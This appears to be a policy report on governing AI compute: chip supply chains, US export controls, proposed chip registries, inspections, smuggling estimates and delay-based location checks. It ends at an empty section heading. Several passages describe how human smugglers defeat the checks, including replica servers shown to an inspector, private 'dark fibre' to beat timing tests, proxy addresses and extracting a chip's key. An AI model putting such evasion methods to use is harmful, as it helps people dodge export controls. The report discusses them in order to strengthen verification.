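# Governing the supply of AI compute: where it comes from, who controls it, and how access is granted and withdrawn

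## What AI compute is and whose hands it passes through

AI compute is the computing power that organisations use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, together with the hardware that supplies it. Most of it comes from AI chips, which are processors that do a very large number of simple calculations at once. The American company Nvidia designs the best known of them, including the H100 and H200. Many in the industry still call these chips graphics processing units (GPUs) because earlier versions were used to draw images on screens, before researchers began training AI systems on them in earnest around 2010.

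Manufacturers mount several chips in a server, a computer that other machines reach over a network. A standard H100 server holds eight. Operators stack the servers in racks inside a data centre, a building that supplies electricity, cooling and fast connections. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) write in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that a large data centre can cost up to several billion dollars, and that it typically takes tens of thousands of chips to develop an advanced model.

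### Training and inference

A model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers called weights. In training, the developer runs large amounts of data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the output is good enough. Inference is the use of the finished weights to answer a question or carry out a task.

Training takes the most compute of any step in making a model, in one concentrated burst. The chips must exchange results constantly, so large training runs needed chips in one place as of *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024). Inference takes little compute per answer, and one copy of a model needs relatively few chips, but a popular service runs many copies for as long as it has customers. The two also look different from outside, because a cluster serving customers needs constant internet traffic, whereas a training cluster mostly reads data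 stored beside it (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, 2024).

A developer that loses its chips halfway through training loses time, but it can resume from a saved copy of the partly trained model if it finds chips elsewhere. If a business loses the chips it uses for inference, its service stops immediately. Because an H100 can do either job, a seller cannot tell from the type of chip which one the buyer will use it for.

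### One chip, from design to deployment

An H100 begins as a design at Nvidia, which has no chip factories of its own. Nvidia sends the design to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. For the most advanced AI chips, the foundry is nearly always TSMC of Taiwan. TSMC prints circuits on silicon with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The foundry produces a wafer, a disc of silicon that carries many unfinished chips. A packager then cuts up the wafer, joins each chip to its memory, and seals and tests the result. TSMC does part of this work itself, and specialist companies do the rest.

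The finished chip goes to a server maker such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that some customers buy directly from Nvidia, some from a server maker, and others through middlemen. The first layer of middlemen consists of distributors, which are wholesalers that rarely deal with the final customer. Only a few matter, mainly TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. They supply the second layer, resellers, which are numerous, often small, and spread across the world. A chip may therefore reach its destination through a firm that few people in Washington or at Nvidia have heard of, which is why smugglers use intermediaries and third countries.

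Once an engineer installs a server in a rack, its chips often stay there for the rest of their working life. The buyer is often a compute provider, a company that rents out computing power. It may be a large general cloud company, such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure, or a specialist in AI chips. Heim and colleagues explain that developers rent because the buildings and hardware cost so much up front and because large operators run them more cheaply. Developers use the chips by sending instructions over the network, which is called remote access.

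The business that deploys the model, such as a bank with a customer-service assistant, comes last. It usually rents no chips. Its software sends a request to a model that the developer or a cloud company hosts, and receives an answer. The bank may not know which chips produced the answer or which country they are in.

| Stage | Who owns the chip | Who holds it | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Nobody yet; the designer owns the design | Nobody | Nobody |
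| Foundry | The foundry, until the designer takes delivery | The foundry | Nobody |
| Packager | Usually the designer | The packager | Nobody |
| Server maker | The server maker, once it has bought the chip | The server maker | Nobody, apart from tests |
| Distributor | The distributor | The distributor, or its warehouse or carrier | Nobody |
| Reseller | The reseller | The reseller, or a distributor that ships for it | Nobody |
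| Data centre and compute provider | The provider, or a finance company that leases the chip to it | The operator of the building | The provider's customers |
| Model developer | As above | As above | The developer |
| Deploying business | As above | As above | The developer or host, at the business's request |

The upper rows give the common arrangement. Contracts fix the moment at which title passes, and companies seldom publish them.

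Up to and including the reseller, a chip's owner and holder are mostly the same firm or close business partners, and nobody is using the chip. In the data centre, the owner, holder and user can be different companies. The owner has the right to sell the chip, the holder can unplug it, and the user decides what it computes, within the owner's terms. A landlord that houses another company's servers can cut the power to chips it does not own, though this would probably breach its contract. A company in China can use a chip that a Singaporean firm owns and keeps in Singapore. Chinese companies rented chips this way to train and run models, as Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reported in November 2026.

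One company can also fill several of these roles. Google designs AI chips, runs them in its own data centres and trains its own models on them. Heim and colleagues count such companies as compute providers too, so that an AI developer cannot avoid a rule on providers by calling its own compute use internal.

### Total processing performance

The United States restricts exports of AI chips and identifies the powerful ones mainly by their total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, which is the number of binary digits in each value in the calculation.

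The multiplication is there because a chip can trade precision for speed. With values half as long, an AI chip will typically do about twice as many operations a second. A plain count of operations would make the same chip look twice as powerful at 8 bits as at 16, whereas the product stays about the same. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so:

990 × 16 = 15,840, or roughly 15,800 TPP.

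Aggregate TPP is the total TPP of a group of chips. A server with eight H100s has about 127,000. US regulations, as CustomsMobile carried them in August 2026, require licence applicants to add up the TPP of every chip in an item and enter the total on the form. A November 2026 rule on rented compute sets its threshold at 12 million aggregate TPP, which works out at about 758 H100s, or some 95 such servers. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats a press estimate of about 750 chips, whether H100s or H200s.

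The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, but the H200 has more and faster memory and is quicker at much inference work. TPP measures theoretical peak arithmetic performance and does not account for memory or how fast chips can pass data to one another. It is a good first filter and a rough guide to real performance.

### Export licences, and why US law applies abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export controls, which are set out in the Export Administration Regulations. An export licence is BIS's permission to send a specified item to a specified recipient. Whether a seller needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and how they will use it.

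Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that before November 2026, sellers of advanced AI chips needed a licence to sell to about 40 countries. They also needed one for any buyer anywhere whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, were in China, another country under a US arms embargo, or Macau. A Singaporean company with no such parent could buy without one. BIS announces in advance how it will judge licence applications, and that policy can matter more than the requirement itself. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

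An H100 spends most of its life outside the United States, and the US government claims jurisdiction there too. The regulations cover the first export, any "reexport" from one foreign country to another, and any "transfer (in-country)", which is a change of user or use within a single country. Under the foreign direct product rules, they can also cover goods that have never been in the United States, such as a chip made in Taiwan using American technology, software or equipment. BIS added to these rules in December 2024. US officials sum up the principle as "the law follows the goods", a phrase that Avellar and Grunewald quote.

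The rules are harder to enforce abroad. BIS can fine a foreign reseller on its own authority, but a criminal case requires an indictment by the Justice Department and then extradition. Tracing chips that a foreign company has bought may require reading its records and visiting its premises, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that this is practical without an agreement between the two governments. Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what a later buyer does unless they had "knowledge" that the chips were headed somewhere forbidden. They must ask questions when there are obvious warning signs, and they may not avoid knowledge by refusing to look.

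For a long time, the law covered chips but not the computing done on them. BIS had advised that its regulations did not apply to companies selling computational capacity, because they ship nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The November 2026 rule departs from that advice when companies from listed countries remotely use large volumes of compute.

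### Why compute is easier to govern than the rest of AI

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the best target for governments that want to regulate AI, because it has four properties that data, algorithms and skilled people mostly lack.

Compute is detectable at scale because tens of thousands of chips need a big building, a great deal of power and permits for both. By one estimate, only about 140 data centres of the largest class existed in 2023. However, an operator could hide one underground or inside another industrial site, and finding a data centre does not reveal which models run there.

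AI compute is excludable, which means that somebody can keep others from using it. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect it from the network or the power supply, and while one person's calculation occupies the chip, nobody else's can. By contrast, anyone can copy an algorithm once it is public. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed.

AI compute is much easier to measure than the talent of a research team, because inspectors can count chips and manufacturers publish their speeds, as the TPP calculation illustrates. The supply is also concentrated. A handful of firms dominate chip design, one foundry makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, and one company makes the machines that the foundry needs. A government that can influence those firms can influence the supply.

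The argument is now close to standard. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* repeats it and cites the same paper, so its wide acceptance rests on one line of reasoning rather than several independent findings. The paper also describes where the argument fails. Better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for a given ability, and some specialised models need little to begin with. Heim and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes better than people can and took about a hundredth of the compute of GPT-4.

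Detectability suffers most when compute is rented. Satellite images show the same building whoever its customers are, and customs records show the same lawful delivery to Singapore whether the firm there serves local hospitals or a laboratory in Beijing. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that developers can avoid checks on location or shipments by renting in another jurisdiction.

Rented compute is still excludable, but the provider controls access. It can shut out a customer far faster than any government can recover a shipped chip, and the state has that power only if the law lets it give the provider orders. Concentration is also weaker. Heim and colleagues described a consolidating market for rented compute in 2024, but by November 2026 Reuters was reporting that data centre capacity had proliferated in countries such as Singapore, and a customer whom one provider turns away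 can try another.

Quantifiability holds up best, at least for the provider, which meters usage to bill for it. Heim and colleagues think the provider could probably use these records to tell a large training run from other work and estimate how much compute the run used. Outsiders have those figures only if the provider shares them, and if a customer splits its inference evenly across five providers, each sees only a fifth of the total.

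A regulator or customer needs to know three things about any block of compute. The first is which firms made, sold and resold the chips, and whether each transfer was lawful. The second is who controls the compute now, which may be the owner, the operator of the building, the company renting the chips or a parent company of any of them. The third is who can take it away, by refusing a licence, ending a contract or switching off the machines, and how much warning the people who depend on it would get.

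## Recording where chips come from and who holds them

An investigator tracing which firms made, sold and resold a chip needs records that identify that particular chip. A complete set would document its chain of custody, a record of everyone who has held it from manufacture to disposal. In the summer of 2026, BIS had no such set for AI chips. It had licence applications and export filings, companies had their own invoices and inventories, and an investigator could piece these together for a few shipments at a time. Some researchers want a chip registry instead, a database in which owners enter each chip's identity, owner and location and keep the entries current.

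### Identifying a chip

Manufacturers give every AI chip and server a serial number. The number is easy to read off a label, but someone can move the label to another device. Advanced AI chips also have an identifier that is much harder to copy, a secret cryptographic key that is unique to each chip and stays inside it. To check a chip's identity, an inspector sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with its key, and the inspector tests the signature against the matching public key from the manufacturer. A chip with a different key cannot produce a valid signature, and the random number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer. This is a form of attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about its identity or software.

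A chip has to be running to perform attestation. While it sits in a crate or a warehouse, an inspector can check only its label. Because people can forge labels, Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers for a quick screen and attestation, which takes more time and equipment, to confirm.

### The paper trail

The records start with a BIS licence, or documents showing that an exception applies, and the buyer's statement of who will use the chips and for what. A purchase order and a commercial invoice record the sale. Before the goods leave the United States, the exporter or its freight forwarder files the shipment details electronically and receives a transaction number as proof of filing. An air waybill, or a bill of lading for sea and other freight, lists the contents and the parties. The recipient's warehouse logs what arrives.

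An auditor can pick chips at random and compare their documents. If a licence covers 100 servers for a firm in Kuala Lumpur, the invoice and the waybill should list the same firm and number, and the warehouse log should show 100 arriving. If it shows 80, the auditor asks about the other 20. Certifiers of sustainable commodities trace goods similarly. Avellar and Grunewald think software could do much of the reading, but they would limit the check to direct sales by US companies and their foreign subsidiaries, because foreign resellers' records are so hard to get.

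The US part of the trail also misses many chips. A server built in Taiwan around TSMC's chips can go to Malaysia without any US export filing. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner (2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*) that manufacturing abroad makes it much harder for US law enforcement to detect diversion, the movement of a chip to a place, owner or use that its sale did not authorise.

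Documents can also match one another and still be false. According to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025), prosecutors said the man's shipping papers described H100 and H200 chips as "adapter modules, adapter cards and computer servers". An auditor who only compared the invoice with the waybill might have found nothing wrong. The payments looked much more suspicious, because a shell company with almost no assets had received more than $50 million in transfers that prosecutors tied to China.

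Investigators can still find leads in trade records. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that traces smuggling through public data, used them to map routes by which restricted Nvidia chips reach China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, C4ADS found $13.4 million of advanced chips that had moved through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025. Some of the most valuable shipments had suspiciously round import values and no entry for weight, freight or insurance. Vietnam has chip-testing plants, which give shippers an innocent reason to send chips there. Other alleged schemes involve billions of dollars, so public trade data probably reveals only a small part of the traffic.

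### One chip's record, and where it goes stale

A registry would link a chip's identifier to its paperwork and add an entry whenever the chip is later sold, leased, moved, repaired or disposed of. No standard form exists, so the record below is an invented example for an H100 in an eight-chip server.

| Field | Example entry | Who would supply it | What makes it out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | H100, serial number, public half of its built-in key | Designer | Nothing, unless someone swaps the label |
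| Server | Server serial number, position 3 of 8 | Server maker | A technician replaces the chip |
| Legal basis | Licence number or exception, end-use statement | Exporter | The user or use changes |
| Shipment | Invoice, waybill and warehouse log numbers | Exporter, carrier and recipient | The next shipment |
| Owner | A reseller in Singapore | Seller and buyer | A sale |
| Holder and site | The reseller's warehouse in Singapore | Whoever holds the chip | A move |
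| Lessee | None | Owner | A lease or sublease |
| Status | New, in storage | Whoever holds the chip | Installation, repair, theft or disposal |
| Last check | Date, method and name of checker | Inspector | The passing of time |

In January every entry is correct. In March the reseller sells the server to a finance company in Singapore, which leases it to a compute provider in the Malaysian state of Johor. The owner, site, lessee and status have all changed, and no one company has first-hand knowledge of all four. If the law requires only sellers to report, the reseller will record the finance company as the new owner but not the lease, and the registry will show the chip in Singapore when it is running in Johor.

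In June the chip fails. A technician replaces it and sends it away for repair, and the repairer later sells it as a refurbished part. Unless the technician and the repairer both report this, the registry still shows the original chip in position 3. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 chips at a US supercomputing centre where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, an operator with 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year. When the lease ends, the finance company may sell the server to a dealer who has never heard of the original licence.

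Innocent lapses like these make smuggling harder to detect. An inspector who finds an unexpected chip in position 3 cannot tell from the record whether a technician forgot to log a replacement or somebody sold the original to a smuggler. The more often honest owners forget, the harder it is to pick out the real cases among the false alarms.

Investigators have found similar gaps in real sales. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reports that Nvidia sold its most advanced chips to at least two American companies controlled by Chinese-owned firms, and that some companies of this kind then leased or sold such chips to companies in Southeast Asia. Nvidia's public filings count the original sales as American, so a record that ended with Nvidia's invoice would show only a domestic sale.

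US law does little to keep records of chips' origins and holders current. The ordinary record-keeping rules for exports do not require inventory logs. BIS does require them from Data Center Validated End Users, which are foreign data centres it approves in advance. These operators must also report twice a year.

### Checking the record against the chips

Avellar and Grunewald describe several ways to test whether the chips are where the records place them, and rate each one.

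| Check | Maturity | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | Established | High | Invasive |
| Video inspection with fixed cameras | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Video walkthrough that an auditor directs | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
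| Random return requests | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |

"High" means that state-linked buyers, firms hiding behind shell companies and professional brokers would all find the check difficult to evade. "Medium" means that a sophisticated actor could get round it, and "low" means that a moderately resourced one could defeat it alone. Avellar and Grunewald say these ratings are their own judgements, not test results.

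For an on-site inspection, the operator first sends its licence, its inventory, a plan of the racks and the names of the staff who will meet the inspectors. The inspectors choose serial numbers at random, find those devices, photograph them with time and location stamps, and compare the results with the inventory. They need to know beforehand which devices should be there, but BIS's files are a poor guide because licence applications and export filings show the total a company has received over the years, not what it has now.

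The sample need not be large. If an operator has secretly sold a fraction *f* of its chips and an inspector checks *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one missing is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If a tenth of an operator's chips are missing, checking 20 gives about an 88 per cent chance of discovering the loss. If one in a hundred is missing, 20 checks give only about an 18 per cent chance, and reaching 95 per cent takes about 300. The number of checks needed hardly depends on how many chips a large operator owns, so inspectors can police big buyers at fairly low cost but will often miss small thefts. The calculation also assumes that the operator cannot pass off a fake as the missing chip.

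Inspecting a data centre by video costs less than travelling to it, but video is easier to fake. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material, uses fixed cameras in housings that show signs of tampering. Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing each data-centre camera in view of another, so that anyone who interferes with one is recorded by the other. In a video walkthrough, staff carry the camera and follow the auditor's instructions, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. Unscripted requests make it harder to substitute old footage or a live deepfake.

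The IAEA's early inspections in Iraq concentrated on individual facilities and failed to detect a secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Any check that starts from a list could fail in the same way, including chip inspections limited to registered sites.

Under a system of random return requests, BIS would pick a serial number from the registry and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office, where staff would examine it and send it back. This should cause little extra disruption because operators already have procedures for replacing failed chips, and BIS could lend a spare in the meantime. These offices would need secure storage and staff trained to recognise replicas and altered serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore start with a few places at high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand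 and Malaysia.

CSET's researchers are more sceptical. Feldgoise told Tavenner that mail-in inspections fall short on security, and that of the methods they reviewed, only physical inspections and delay-based location verification, which times a chip's replies to trusted servers, met all their criteria. The 48-hour limit does look generous for places a few hours' flight from China, because an operator that had sent its chips to China might fly one back in time. Requiring an established courier such as FedEx only partly prevents this, since the courier might collect the chip after the flight. A request for 50 chips at once would be much harder to meet. Return requests probably deserve their "high" rating only for large samples and short deadlines, and BIS does not have the registry it would need to select chips.

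### The Super Micro case

US prosecutors allege that smugglers defeated an on-site inspection, the check with the best record of use. The indictment is dated 17 March 2026, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), and a court unsealed it two days later. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced charges against a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, a sales manager in its Taiwan office and a contractor for conspiring to send about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China in breach of export controls.

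Prosecutors say that a company in Southeast Asia was the buyer of the servers on paper, and that brokers sent most of them on to China. They allege that when a US Commerce Department officer came to inspect the servers, the conspirators had set out non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

The contractor pleaded guilty to four conspiracy counts in October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The co-founder pleaded not guilty and was due to stand trial on 2 November 2026, and the sales manager was a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which denies knowing of the scheme.

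If the account is right, the officer had a correct list of serial numbers and found matching labels. Switching on a few servers would have exposed the replicas, and attestation would have done so more reliably. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing that equipment works, looking for tampered labels and checking visitors' and hosts' credentials in advance. Comparing the company's purchase records with the size of its buildings might have helped even sooner because, according to the indictment, it did not have the capacity to store or use as many servers as it was buying.

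### How many chips were smuggled

Tavenner writes that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, citing an unnamed estimate. The closest match is *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's growth. It estimates 466,000 chips, with a 90 per cent interval from 211,000 to 1.09 million. Adjusted for each chip's speed, the total is about 660,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of all the compute in China.

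Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. The first started from allegations in indictments and news investigations, which covered about 157,000 chips. Epoch AI lowered that total to account for accusations that may be false and chips that may not have reached China, then raised it to account for undiscovered schemes. The second multiplied the estimated number of Chinese dealers in 2024 (38 to 150) by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers. The first method gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second 700,000, and Epoch AI combined the two estimates.

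Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing what share of smuggling investigators discover. Epoch AI's middle guess is a quarter, with a range from a tenth to four-fifths. It based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud because nobody has measured the rate for chips. The Super Micro case and one against Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that denies wrongdoing, account for about 130,000 of the 157,000 chips in the allegations.

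Other estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) gave a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure to estimate 378,000 for the two years. Epoch AI also modelled its dealer calculation on the CNAS one, so the three estimates share many assumptions, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. It is reasonable to think that smugglers moved at least 100,000 chips in those years, but far less certain that they moved 450,000. None of these figures includes chips that Chinese companies rented abroad.

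### Who would run a registry

Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS run a chip registry. BIS could then select chips for return requests and compare reports from different companies. If a server maker reported selling 1,000 chips to a firm that had registered 800, BIS would know to look for the other 200. Ideally the registry would include re-exports from third countries, but this would require the cooperation of foreign resellers and governments, and many may not cooperate.

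BIS may also lack the means. Its technology is outdated, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that the $450 million the Trump administration requested for 2027 would close the resource gap. They propose relying partly on private auditors accredited by BIS, but no accreditation scheme existed when they wrote. A designer such as Nvidia could also do the checking, since it starts with a full list of the chips it made. Nvidia has already counted the chips of one customer, Megaspeed. According to news reports quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 chips, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. But a designer profits from the sales it would be policing, so someone independent would need to check its work.

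An international registry could track chips across borders without relying on US jurisdiction. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a proposal by Ramiah and colleagues that combines chip registries with caps on how much computation a chip may do and licences that work offline. Ansari stresses that the international schemes depend on technology that is not yet good enough. This is a stronger objection to the caps than to the registry, which needs little beyond serial numbers and a database. Governments would still have to agree on who may read the registry and who may carry out inspections, and a country that wanted to hide chips could decline to join.

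Chips already in use are harder to record than new ones. Epoch AI estimated that smuggled compute made up about 3 per cent of the world's stock, which implies a total stock of some 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A registry of new sales alone would omit all of these chips. Governments could give existing owners a deadline to declare their chips, then investigate the unclaimed serial numbers. Some of those would belong to scrapped chips or careless owners, and holders of smuggled chips might claim them under false addresses, but investigators would have fewer chips to check than if they started with every chip sold.

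Owners have good reasons to want their entries kept private. If the registry were public, competitors could see how much compute a company has, and thieves and hostile governments could see where it is. The United States already keeps its electronic export filings confidential for commercial and national security reasons. Regulators could restrict what others see, for example by letting a second-hand buyer check only whether a serial number has a clean history.

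A chip registry's database would probably cost less than tracking the chips. Following chips by hand from the factory is expensive, and accounting for millions of them at every stage is hard, as Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* points out. A registry shifts much of that work to owners, resellers and repairers, who must report each change, while the government pays for inspections. Inspecting only a sample of chips limits the government's costs but not the reporting burden, which would be heaviest for small resellers. Exempting small sales could ease that burden, but smugglers would then split their orders to qualify.

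### Malaysia's planned disclosure law

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 12 November 2026 that a planned law would require data centres to disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import, as The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reported. Applicants for new data centres would also have to name the operator and location, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

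The duty was not in force at the end of that month. According to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), the government expected to put the bill to Parliament in 2027, and the minister said that it would cover only chips subject to US export controls. Meanwhile, his ministry was collecting customer information but did not yet have details of operators' customers in China. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reports that, under the existing rules, importers need no licence to bring AI chips into Malaysia but have needed a permit since July 2025 to send US-origin chips out again. Data centres do not have to disclose their end users.

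Johari said that some parties had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips and later re-exported them. A single import declaration would not reveal this, because it would not record the chips leaving. A data centre owner who rents space for other companies' servers may also know little about who uses them, and most operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients. Electricity readings offer a rough cross-check, though a fall in power use could equally mean that customers had left.

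The minister did not say whether operators would have to declare models and serial numbers, or whether officials would inspect. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* reported that when Johari was asked about alleged re-exports, he told Malaysian media he needed names and shipping manifests before he could proceed. If operators declared serial numbers and a chip from a Johor data centre later turned up in Shenzhen, officials would know which company to ask for those records, which they could not learn from a count of chips alone.

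## Checking where installed chips are

Even with a full list of serial numbers, Malaysian officials would have to send someone into each data centre to see whether the chips were there. Delay-based location verification would let them do part of this check remotely. A trusted server sends a message to a running chip, times the reply and calculates the farthest away the chip could be. The method is far too imprecise to identify a building, and a chip without power cannot reply. But a regulator could test every connected chip every day, which no team of inspectors could do.

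### How timing a reply limits the distance

Take the H100 that a compute provider runs in Johor, and suppose that BIS has a server in Singapore. The check has four steps:

1. The server generates a random number, sends it to the chip and starts its own clock.
2. The chip signs the number and sends back the signature.
3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives.
4. The server checks the signature.

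This is the attestation check that an inspector would run on site, with a clock added. The time limits the distance because no signal travels faster than light. The message has to go out and come back, so the chip can be no farther away than half the distance a signal could cover in that time:

distance ≤ speed × time ÷ 2.

Suppose a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply 10 milliseconds after sending a request. Light travels about 300 km per millisecond and the signal has to go both ways, so the chip is within 300 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km of the server. Signals in optical fibre travel at roughly two-thirds of that speed, about 200 km per millisecond, which lowers the limit to 1,000 km. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there.

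| Where the chip is | Distance from Singapore | Fastest possible reply at the speed of light | Fastest possible reply in fibre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johor Bahru | 25 km | 0.2 ms | 0.3 ms |
| Kuala Lumpur | 315 km | 2 ms | 3 ms |
| Bangkok | 1,430 km | 10 ms | 14 ms |
| Hainan, southern China | 2,000 km | 13 ms | 20 ms |
| Shenzhen | 2,600 km | 17 ms | 26 ms |

These figures are straight-line distances and theoretical minimum times. Cables bend and network equipment along the way adds a little time, so a chip that is actually in Kuala Lumpur will take longer than 3 milliseconds to respond.

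### What an operator can fake

A quick reply proves that a chip is near the server, because the signal can't travel faster than light. A slow reply could mean that the chip is far away, that the connection is congested or indirect, or that the operator is delaying the reply. The server can repeat the challenge many times and keep the fastest result, since one quick reply is enough to clear the chip.

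A smuggler might leave an ordinary computer in Singapore to forward each challenge to the chip in Shenzhen. This wouldn't shorten the response time, because the challenge and the signature would still have to travel between the two cities. But if the smuggler could copy the secret key out of the chip, the computer in Singapore could sign without contacting Shenzhen. The method therefore depends on the key staying inside the chip, and on nobody tampering with the server.

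A subtler weakness is that the regulator may assume too low a signal speed. Suppose ordinary internet traffic takes 40 milliseconds to travel from Shenzhen to Singapore and back, and an official clears any chip that answers a server in Singapore within 30. An operator with a private, nearly straight cable could answer from Shenzhen in 27 or 28. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns about this use of "dark fibre", meaning cable free of the usual congested traffic. The official could prevent it by assuming that signals travel at the speed of light and clearing only chips that answer in under 13 milliseconds, the minimum for a round trip from Hainan. But many chips that really are in Bangkok would probably fail that test and need a server closer to them.

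How close the servers must be depends on what the check has to show. IAPS considers it feasible now to show that a chip is not in a forbidden country, but finds that working out where the chip is still has several unsolved problems. It estimates that delay-based methods are precise to between 10 and 1,000 km, which is good enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen. Showing that a chip in Hanoi is not in China would require a server in or near the city that gets replies within about a millisecond, because the border is less than 200 km away.

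A chip that never responds to a location check is harder to deal with. It may be broken, in storage or in China, and the regulator will notice that it isn't responding only if there is a registry of the chips that should be. IAPS recommends combining location checks with a registry. It also suggests watching for sudden changes in response time, because a chip that has responded in 2 milliseconds for a year and now takes 35 may have moved, though its data centre may just have changed its connection.

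A chip's response shows roughly where the chip is, but not who is using it. If the provider in Johor rents the H100 to a laboratory in Beijing, the chip still responds to the Singapore server in a millisecond or two and passes the check. The check can therefore detect diversion to a forbidden place but not remote access from one.

### Satellites, internet addresses and the CSET study

The Global Positioning System (GPS) can fix a position to within 3 to 100 metres, but its signals often fail to get through the walls of a data centre, and IAPS estimates that equipment to fake them costs as little as $200. Network-based methods, which estimate a chip's position from its internet address or from nearby phone masts and wifi routers, are also easy to manipulate.

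In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips, which need an export licence for China, at internet addresses registered there, as The Vanguard USA reported in *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). Lava cautioned that the chips could have been elsewhere, with a proxy or tunnel routing their traffic through China. A smuggler could do the reverse and give chips in Shenzhen a Singaporean address. A quick signed reply to a server in southern China would have shown that the B300s were nearby, but only if their owner had agreed to take part. Delay-based verification lets owners prove where their chips are, but it is of little use for finding chips that someone wants to hide.

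In October 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET published a comparison of the main ways to check where chips are, which Feldgoise described in his interview with Tavenner. They reviewed five families of methods: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation mechanisms. Geolocation mechanisms include GPS, network-based methods and delay-based verification, which CSET calls ping-based. They judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

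Every method except physical inspections and delay-based verification fell short on security, and some also failed on verifiability or accuracy. Avellar and Grunewald are less strict, and would use video checks and return requests because BIS could introduce them within about a year. CSET's researchers recommend that BIS initially let companies choose any method that meets the four criteria, which at present means physical inspections or delay-based verification.

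To compare the costs, they simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling the cost of the two methods and how many diverted chips each could expect to detect. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar in any scenario.

The result is so one-sided because, once a server is running, another challenge costs almost nothing, while another inspection requires another trip. The server can also challenge every chip, but inspectors check only a sample. If an operator with 10,000 chips has secretly sold 100 of them, those 100 will fail to respond.

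The simulation is weaker evidence of how much smuggling the method would stop. Its results depend on assumptions about smugglers, who would change their behaviour once the checks began, and Feldgoise said the amount of smuggling the checks would deter is unknowable. He also said delay-based verification has serious limitations. The researchers want physical inspections alongside it, especially to follow up suspicious results. For example, an inspector would have to visit the data centre to find out whether those 100 unresponsive chips are broken or gone.

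### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

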